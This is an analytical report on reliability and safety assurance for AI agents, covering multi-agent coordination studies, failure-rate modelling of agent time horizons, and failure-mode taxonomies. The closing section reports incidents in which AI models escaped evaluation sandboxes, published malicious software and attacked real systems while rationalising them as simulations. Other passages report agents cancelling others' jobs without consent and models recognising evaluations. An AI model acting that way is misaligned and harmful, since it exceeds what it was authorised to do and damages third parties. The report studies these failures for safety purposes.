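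The calculation is also cheap. A program can keep a count of the requirements that each rule still lacks, and reduce it when a capability arrives. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules that each require at most *k* of them, the work grows in proportion to

$$n+mk$$

For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with up to five requirements each, this takes about 51,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Subgroups don't need separate tests. Removing an agent can't make new capabilities available, so if the whole group is safe, every subgroup is safe too.

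It is hard to know all the rules. Among 100 tools, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of them might allow something that nobody has thought of. If a rule is missing, the closure may make a dangerous system look safe. An unnecessary rule can only cause a false alarm, so an analyst who isn't sure whether a combination is dangerous can include it. Language models add to the difficulty because what they can do depends on the prompt and may vary between attempts.

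*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents in a complex system, even though they usually can't predict every accident. For example, they can remove a hazard or separate parts that don't need to interact. In the office, the company could block all outgoing email from the group. No combination of tools could then leak data by email, even one that nobody has discovered. This is a form of the inability argument, and it fails if an agent can also send data through a web form.

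### Contracts between components

Contracts state what each component assumes and guarantees, so engineers can check components one at a time and still account for how they fit together. Suppose a sorting program guarantees a list in alphabetical order, and a search program guarantees to find any name on an alphabetical list. Engineers can verify the two programs separately. Because the sorting program's guarantee meets the search program's assumption, the pair will find any name on the list.

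This approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, works in software when the terms are exact enough for a tool to check, such as a requirement that a list be in alphabetical order. For the small programs inside devices, Ladkin suggests SPARK, a programming language that lets programmers write contracts in the code and prove that the code satisfies them.

Contracts could have exposed the error in the Mars lander by putting two conflicting statements on paper. The program assumed that a signal from the legs meant touchdown, but the legs' designers could not have guaranteed that, because they expected noise when the legs unfolded. The leak in the office example is harder to catch this way, because each agent might keep a reasonable contract and still take part in it, unless somebody adds a term that forbids passing records to an agent with outside email. Whoever writes that term has to know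 that the combination is dangerous, which is the same obstacle as before.

Both parties also have to agree that a guarantee exists. Ladkin's research group once based its security policy on the assumption that its university's network administrators would keep out unauthorized users. An intruder obtained an administrator's login and wrecked 3 gigabytes of log files and other material. When Ladkin called to report the breach, the network's administrator answered, "oh, well, we can't do everything."

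AI components rarely meet a guarantee every time, so their contracts may have to include error rates. The sum of these rates is an upper limit on how often a chain fails, or any other system that needs all its components to work. But each component's rate has to be measured on the kind of inputs the previous component produces, because a test on neat, artificial inputs might give a much lower rate.

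Zheng and colleagues describe what a contract for an AI component would have to cover. If a car's vision module reports a pedestrian, it should also report where and when the detection applies, how uncertain it is, and under what conditions such detections are reliable. The contract must also specify units and coordinates. When its assumptions don't hold, the module should report "unknown" so that the rest of the car doesn't act on a guess.

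### When the interface is ordinary language

Agents often communicate in ordinary sentences, which are much harder to specify in a contract. In the maintenance assistant, a program that checks only the format will accept "this procedure is current" whether or not it is true. The sentence is also ambiguous, because "current" might mean the newest version that the retriever found or the version now in force.

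Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much worse agents perform when they have to communicate to solve a problem. They chose 32 puzzles that a single agent could usually solve with all the information, and tested 11 models, many of them now old, from seven providers. Two copies of a model each received part of the information and exchanged messages until they had an answer. The weakest models were roughly half as successful in pairs as alone. Stronger models lost less, but even the best did somewhat worse in pairs.

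Each agent could solve the whole puzzle, so the loss came from the conversation. In failed conversations, agents more often stated facts that neither had received, or didn't ask for facts they lacked. They also tended not to combine their two sets of information or recheck the answer. Instructions aimed at these four problems recovered a substantial part of the loss.

A contract could require agents to take every claim from a stated source. But Sun and colleagues needed another language model to judge whether the agents in each conversation had done so, and such a judge also makes mistakes.

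It may be better to keep the most important claims out of free text. The maintenance assistant could pass on a procedure's number and version, and an ordinary program could compare them with a register of current procedures. This fits what Zheng and colleagues advise, which is to check a model's output independently wherever someone can specify the correct output exactly. Such a check doesn't help with a claim like "the customer seems to have agreed", because there is no register to compare it with.

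### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well as a team. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The manager split a job into eight parts, one for each programmer. A single agent did the same job for comparison. The researchers tested five models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and setup.

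In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000. Both goals can't be met. If *x* of the 100 test patients receive treatment, the average cost in dollars is

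$$\frac{4000x+500(100-x)}{100}=500+35x$$

so the budget covers only 14 patients, half of the 28 who had sepsis. The agents had to choose between patients and money, and the researchers used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program missed on average 16 or 17 more patients out of 28 than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

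Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which Leveson identified at Texas City. The programmers tended to stay within their assigned parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. An agent that does only its assigned part is following instructions, which is usually what its user wants, so each agent could do its job without any of them taking responsibility for the missed patients.

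To test this explanation, the researchers estimated how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, before and after adjusting for whether anybody had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. If those actions explain the improvement, the adjusted estimate should be close to zero.

| Arrangement | Improvement over the basic team (points) | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
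| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work, and it seems to have helped in a different way, by making the agents more cautious within their own parts. The improvement from the group chat could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either.

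The adjusted figures are weaker evidence than they look. The model that labeled the agents' actions knew how each run had turned out, which might have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely on quotations. The improvement from the safety lead is more convincing because the researchers introduced the safety lead themselves and measured the result.

In another job, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. The safety target of 5% misinformation was impossible to meet, even without the competing goal of attracting views, because half of the 90 test articles were misinformation and any list of 50 had to include at least five of them, or 10%. The single agents faced the same limit, so the comparison is still fair. But diffusion of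 responsibility explained the gap much less clearly than in the sepsis job.

The same model therefore had the largest gap in one job and the smallest in the other. A developer can't measure the gap in one job and apply it to another, the way an engineer can apply an environment factor from a handbook. The study covered only Claude models, and it treated the single agent's choices as the standard, although a single agent can also choose badly.

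### A separate agent for each person

Agents that work for different people don't share a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one coordinator that served everybody with a team in which each person had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. The models could handle each request on its own, but the people had to share something scarce, such as a budget or a clinic's calendar.

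The table gives results for three of the settings, with teams whose agents could send each other messages.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
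| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one person had a particular request. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did. Some requests concerned safety, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

The teams went wrong in different ways. With the shared budget, many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent, which Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually finished more valuable work, so a test that measured only the group's total would usually have scored them higher.

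More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time when agents could leave notes in patients' records but couldn't message each other directly, compared with 69.5% when direct messages were allowed. Missing information wasn't the main problem, since in 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

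Among the personal assistants, requests often reached the ordering agent too late. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But when that agent committed to the order, the message was in its context (the text available to the model) only 47% to 67% of the time. When the message came late, the sender had still passed on the request, and the recipient had ordered from the information it had.

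Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which the team had failed, with and without a simple control that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With the block, Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73.1% of these cases and Sonnet 5 teams in 62.3%, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% without it. The block in effect enforces one term of a contract, that no agent orders before reading what the others have sent, but software can't check whether the agent understood the messages.

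These results are stronger evidence of poor coordination than of catastrophic harm. The coordinator does better partly because it sees everybody's requests at once, and people may not want to share that much with one agent. Other remedies worked in some settings. New instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate in the clinic to 95.3%, above the coordinator's original result. With the shared budget, adding a team lead helped teams of every size. But both remedies need somebody with authority over all the agents, and there may be no such person when the agents belong to strangers.

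## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

A single agent's long task also has parts, because the agent usually has to get many steps right in a row. If the chance of failure stayed constant throughout the task, testers could use an agent's results on short tasks to calculate how it would do on long ones. The electronics handbooks use the same assumption of a constant failure rate, but for hours of operation instead of minutes of work.

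### Time horizons

The best-known data come from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest took people about a second and the longest 30 hours. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

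Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β determines how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the human task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

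In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the task suite contained few tasks long enough to be difficult for the model, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

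Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the latest measurements, from November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success threshold. According to that report, this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

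The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the doubling time.

### The half-life hypothesis

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's results. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element:

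$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice and finish a two-day task.

The hypothesis also predicts the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, set *S* to 0.8 and take logarithms:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx0.322$$

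The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate predicts about three times. Measurement error may account for some of the gap. METR (2026) wrote that noise in the human times probably makes 80% horizons look too short and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. By one estimate, correcting the noise would cut those 50% horizons by about 30%. Even if the 80% horizons stayed the same, that would shrink a fivefold difference to about 3.5 times, close to Ord's prediction, but METR couldn't rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

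People didn't fit the constant-rate model. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so with a constant failure rate they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is an arithmetic error.) They actually completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different abilities.

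For agents, Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues looked at failed runs directly and found that this last weakness was changing. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of 31 failures, but o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

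### Why Ord withdrew it

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. New fits to METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale *s* sets how long the agent tends to last. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the rate rises. Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Most models had a κ of around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

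The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table compares two agents with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (κ = 1) | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% |
| Falling rate (κ = 0.6) | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 20% |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. This is a serious gap for safety, since few people would accept an agent that does something dangerous in half of its tasks, or even a fifth.

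### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling rate

Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that differences between tasks can produce the falling curve, so the curve doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, the agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of human work, and on a hard one it has a 70% chance. Both rates are constant. If the agent starts 5,000 tasks of each type, this is what happens:

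| Hours of human work | Easy tasks still on track | Hard tasks still on track | Total | Share that failed in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | |
| 1 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 40% |
| 2 | 4,050 | 450 | 4,500 | 25% |
| 3 | 3,645 | 135 | 3,780 | 16% |

The average failure rate falls from 40% to 16%, and would eventually approach 10%, because the hard tasks fail early and most of the remaining ones are easy. The agent's failure rate on each kind of task stays constant, but mixing the two kinds makes it seem to fall. In electronics, mixed records could make parts that wear out seem to fail at a constant rate.

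Zhao proves that this can account for METR's curve exactly when β is 1 or less, which means the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues' results meet this condition, since they reported 50% horizons four to six times as long as the 80% horizons. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the failure rate rises, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Success rates for tasks of different lengths therefore can't show whether the failure rate is constant, however many tasks METR adds.

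There is good evidence that an agent's success rate differs a lot between tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, six independent runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

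Human minutes may also be a poor unit for a failure rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI is nearly the same across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. If agents failed at a constant rate per human minute, a 30-minute task would be much harder for them than a 2-minute one.

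OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines agents in the company's own research, where the failure rate also depends on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

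*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to derive an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. If an agent with that horizon failed at a constant rate, it would complete between 1% and 11% of tasks that take two to four hours, far below 46%. The comparison is rough, because it depends on Naam's estimate and the two figures may not describe the same model. But a mix of easy and hard work would produce this pattern.

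### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task helps distinguish the two explanations. In the example, the agent succeeds both times with probability 0.9² = 81% on an easy one-hour task and 0.3² = 9% on a hard one, which averages to 45%. If every one-hour task had the same 60% success rate, the agent would succeed both times with probability 0.6² = 36%.

The table also gives 45% as the success rate for a single run on a two-hour task. The two figures match because, with a constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to get through two hours as to get through one hour twice, whatever the mix of tasks. Testers can therefore compare how often agents succeed twice at one task length with how often they succeed once at double that length. If the two are equal, the failure rate within tasks is constant. If double success is rarer, the failure rate falls within tasks, and if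 it is more common, the failure rate rises.

Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's public data and, in the main analyses, found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For nine of the ten models with the longest horizons in the newer data, the 95% interval indicated a rising rate. But none of the ten intervals did when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, so the data don't establish a rising rate either.

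Even with repeated runs, the test assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It could easily be wrong, because METR's long tasks aren't extended versions of its short ones. A long task may start with more instructions to follow or a larger program to understand.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-step tasks and 72% of two-step tasks. It might get the first step right 90% of the time in both, and then the second step 80% of the time. Or the longer task might make both steps harder, so that the agent gets each right about 85% of the time. Recording only whether the agent finished would give 72% in either case. Zhao proves that such records can rule out the prefix assumption only in special cases, for example if agents do better on longer tasks. Otherwise, testers need to check whether a run is still correct partway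 through.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao ran four preregistered experiments that did this. The model was given a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplied its current result by the next number in the first list, then added the next number in the second. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length.

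In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. The other experiments gave similar results, including the fourth, which used another open model, gpt-oss-20b, and compared the first 48 steps of 48-step and 96-step problems.

| Experiment | Model and sampling settings | Drop in success on the shared steps (points) | 95% interval |
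|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B, more random | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, more random | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, recommended | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| 3 | Qwen3-8B, recommended | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| 4 | gpt-oss-20b, recommended | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

With the recommended settings in the second experiment, most of the extra failures in the longer problem came just before the point where the shorter one would have ended. Among runs that reached step 19, Qwen3-8B failed between steps 19 and 24 in 1.8% when the problem ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued.

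Longer lists seem to be the main cause. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the 48-step lists but asked only for the first 24 results, success was 11.5 points lower than with the same request and shorter lists, even though the longer lists added only 144 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more steps also seemed to lower success. That model gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 long runs, but even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the drop would still have been at least 22.8 points.

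Zhao registered the tests in advance and compared each problem with itself, so the results are strong, but they cover only two fairly small models and one kind of arithmetic, with no tools or software to operate. It isn't known how often real agent tasks have the same issue, or how large the effect is for the strongest models.

### Multiplying the steps of one agent

The experiments show that multiplying success rates can give badly wrong predictions even for a single agent. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B completed 87% of the 24-step problems. If the next 24 steps were equally reliable, it would complete about 76% of the 48-step problems (0.87 × 0.87).

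The actual figure was far lower. If the failure rate were constant, each long problem's success rate at step 48 would be the square of its success rate at step 24. Zhao found that the actual rate at step 48 was, on average, 49.5 points below that square. At step 24, 72% of the long runs were still correct. Squaring a success rate can't raise it, so the average square was at most 72%, and at most about 22% of the runs were correct to the end. The failure rate therefore rose as the model went on, on at least some of the long problems. This comparison uses only the long problems, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption.

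Testing the two halves separately wouldn't have revealed the problem. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value, its failure rates returned to about the level of an ordinary 24-step problem. Breaking up a long task this way could make an agent more reliable, but only if something else checks the intermediate result before the agent continues.

To apply the product rule, testers need each step's success rate given that the earlier steps succeeded, and they must measure it on tasks as long as those the agent will do in use. An agent that always asks permission before deleting a file in a ten-minute test might ask less often several hours into a job. Testers can't tell whether it would from Zhao's arithmetic problems, but they could find out by checking that step at fixed points in full-length tasks.

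## What would a mechanism-based assurance of AI require?

A mechanism-based assurance of AI would require six things: a list of failure mechanisms, the conditions that trigger each one, a measured relation between the strength of a trigger and the frequency of failure, an operating profile (how often those conditions occur in use), a model of how a failure spreads and leads to harm, and field data with a record of exposure (how much the system was used). Parts of all six exist for AI, but they are hard to combine because they mostly come from different systems. In this section, components are mainly modules, such as a model, a monitor or a test environment.

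### Mechanisms and symptoms

Lists of AI failures often mix failure modes, which are the ways a failure appears, with the mechanisms that produce it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) merges the two by defining a failure mode as "the specific mechanism through which a system can fail". The difference matters because a tester can't tell from a symptom alone what to change. If an agent deletes the wrong file, for example, the deletion is a symptom. The mechanism might be that the agent relied on an outdated list of files, which a tester can check by giving it older and older lists.

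Pan and colleagues adapt failure modes and effects analysis, a long-established method in which engineers write down how each part can fail, why, and what would prevent it. They sort AI failures into four levels.

1. Technical component. The model, the retriever or the servers produce a bad result, such as a wrong prediction or an unsupported statement.
2. Operational loop. An agent picks the wrong tool, relies on stale memory, retries without limit or asks for help too late, although each output may look plausible.
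3. Agentic conduct. The agent's actions break a rule about authorization, honesty, privacy or safety.
4. Network and governance. The trouble comes from how people have connected or supervised the agents. For example, handoffs lose important facts, or copies of one model fail together.

They then list twelve failure modes with typical causes, warning signals and controls. For an agent's memory, the causes include having no way to retire old records or resolve contradictions, and the controls include filtering what goes in. The list has no failure rates, so a developer can't use it to decide which problem to fix first.

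The levels help engineers decide where to look, but they don't explain a failure. In an example from Pan and colleagues, agents in cybersecurity tests reached real systems. An agent found a way out of its test environment (level 1), kept going past the intended boundary (level 2), acted on real systems without authorization (level 3) and exposed weak oversight (level 4). The four levels describe the same event without explaining why the agent kept going.

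Another list, in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025), has 11 layers, from computer hardware up to groups of agents. Across all these lists, some entries explain more than others.

| Entry | Source | Mechanism or symptom? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | Pan and colleagues | Symptom. A missing document, an outdated one or a bad guess could produce the same false sentence. |
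| Unauthorized action | Pan and colleagues | Symptom. The agent may have misread its permissions or ignored them. |
| Stale memory | Pan and colleagues | Mechanism in outline. Testers can vary the age of the record. |
| Similar models failing on the same inputs | Reid and colleagues | Partly a mechanism. It names the shared cause but not the inputs. |
| Fatigue in a computer's solder joints | Lin and Zhang | Mechanism, with equations from electronics. |
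| Accepting a partner's answer without recomputing it | Sun and colleagues | Mechanism, supported by an experiment. |

### Triggers and how strongly they act

Electronics engineers heat or shake a part to find out what triggers a failure. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to stress an AI system. Testers can run it through more tasks in less time, or give it harder inputs, such as data with errors or hostile instructions. They can also make its surroundings worse, with bad weather for a car or failing tools for an agent. For agents, Pan and colleagues also suggest corrupting the memory and placing forbidden targets within reach. These tests find weak points much faster than random testing, but there is no acceleration factor to convert the failure rate under stress into a failure rate in ordinary use.

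Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of some stresses by comparing an agent's success rate with and without them:

$$R_{\text{fault}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{success rate with faults}}{\text{normal success rate}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that normally completes 80% of tasks, but only 60% when its tools sometimes time out, scores 0.75, the ratio of the two rates. This shows that timeouts matter, but not what would happen with twice as many, because two points can't determine the shape of a curve. Zhao's arithmetic experiments, in which longer lists made the same steps less accurate, also compared only two lengths at a time.

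An experiment can also reveal a mechanism that correlations miss. The four instructions that Sun and colleagues gave to pairs of agents recovered about 38% of the success that pairs had lost compared with single agents. Without the instruction to recompute the answer, the other three recovered only about 10%. Yet in the original conversations, once the researchers knew whether a pair had combined its information, also knowing whether an agent had recomputed the answer barely improved their predictions. Pairs that did one usually did the other, so the researchers had to change recomputing separately to show that it mattered. The experiment used synthetic puzzles, so the size of the effect may differ in real work.

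### The operating profile

To predict how often a known trigger will cause failures, a developer also needs to know how often users' tasks contain it.

A model can treat its task as a test far more often on a benchmark than in real use. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a method Anthropic developed for translating a model's internal activity into English. On one coding benchmark, the translations indicated that Claude was treating 26% of the problems as an evaluation. In real conversations from users who had agreed to share them, the figure was under 1%. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, benchmark results could overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

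Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the harm a failure could do. Developers can use each stage to correct the assumptions of the one before. But they would also have to record how often agents meet conditions such as an impossible task or an unclear permission, which ordinary logs may not label.

### From failure to harm

A failure in one module may cause another elsewhere. Pan and colleagues describe a model from a 2024 simulation of driverless cars by Fenglian Pan and others, in which errors in detecting objects and locating the car could trigger further errors. In simplified form, the rate of errors in module *m* is

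$$\lambda_m(t)=\lambda_m^0(t)+\sum_{n\ne m}\lambda_{m,n}(t)$$

The first term is the module's own error rate, and each of the others is the extra rate caused by earlier errors in module *n*. Suppose an object detector makes two errors an hour by itself and three more because of errors in the car's estimated position. Improving the detector's own performance can then remove at most two of the five. In the simulation, this model fitted the errors better than models that treated the modules as independent.

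The researchers could estimate these terms because they had inserted the original errors themselves. Pan and colleagues know of no comparable long-term record of how errors pass between deployed AI agents. Even a good record of errors would not cover the last step, from a wrong action to harm such as an injured patient or a stolen database. That step depends on what the system can access and who is monitoring it.

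### Field data with exposure

Engineers have long used a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). They log each failure, look for its cause, fix it and check whether failures become less frequent. They call a fall in the failure rate reliability growth. Pan and colleagues count retraining, narrower permissions and stricter policies as fixes for an AI system.

They demonstrate the calculation on old data from driverless cars in California, collected between December 2017 and November 2019. The events are disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, usually without a crash. For each company, the expected number in month *t* is

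$$E[N_t]=x_t\,e^{\alpha+\beta t}$$

where *x*<sub>t</sub> is the number of miles driven. The rate per mile falls over time if β is negative.

Waymo had the most events, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58 events but a rate of 0.593. Event counts without mileage would therefore have made Waymo look worst. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, enough to more than halve it in a year. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, but the monthly figures varied so much that this could be chance.

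For AI agents, exposure could be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues say that no field repository yet records agents' failures together with their exposure and operating conditions. Incident reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but they can't provide a failure rate.

Developers and evaluators use field experience informally. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on how many of those uses gave the model an opportunity to do serious damage.

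### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Four real incidents show how investigators can separate the causes of a failure. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic added a fourth case and published a longer assessment in September. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

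Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details that one of those systems leaked. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated system nearby. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional company in four runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into somebody else's machine.

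The test environment was open to the internet, the instructions were wrong about this, and they didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack. One outside company had built all the tests, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the problem as one in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That is right about the open connection, which was a common cause. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

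But a correct configuration wouldn't have changed how the models reasoned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. So a configuration mistake isn't the only way to expose the problem.

Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To check whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it also found recklessness, a willingness to continue a task despite possible harm.

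In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because of the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements.

The best evidence about causes comes from experiments in which Anthropic edited the records of the incidents and let the models continue.

| Model | Change | Result |
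|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | It mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but still acted in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | None | It acted against the real company in 69% of replays |
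| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Permission to end the task if the environment had failed | It gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay |

Different mechanisms led models to the same failure, attacking a real system. Opus 4.7's reasoning already included the fact that the company was real, so further proof of this made little difference. The model still treated the company as part of the exercise, and information about permission changed its behavior. A developer who grouped the incidents under "unauthorized action" might choose a fix that worked for only one of the models.

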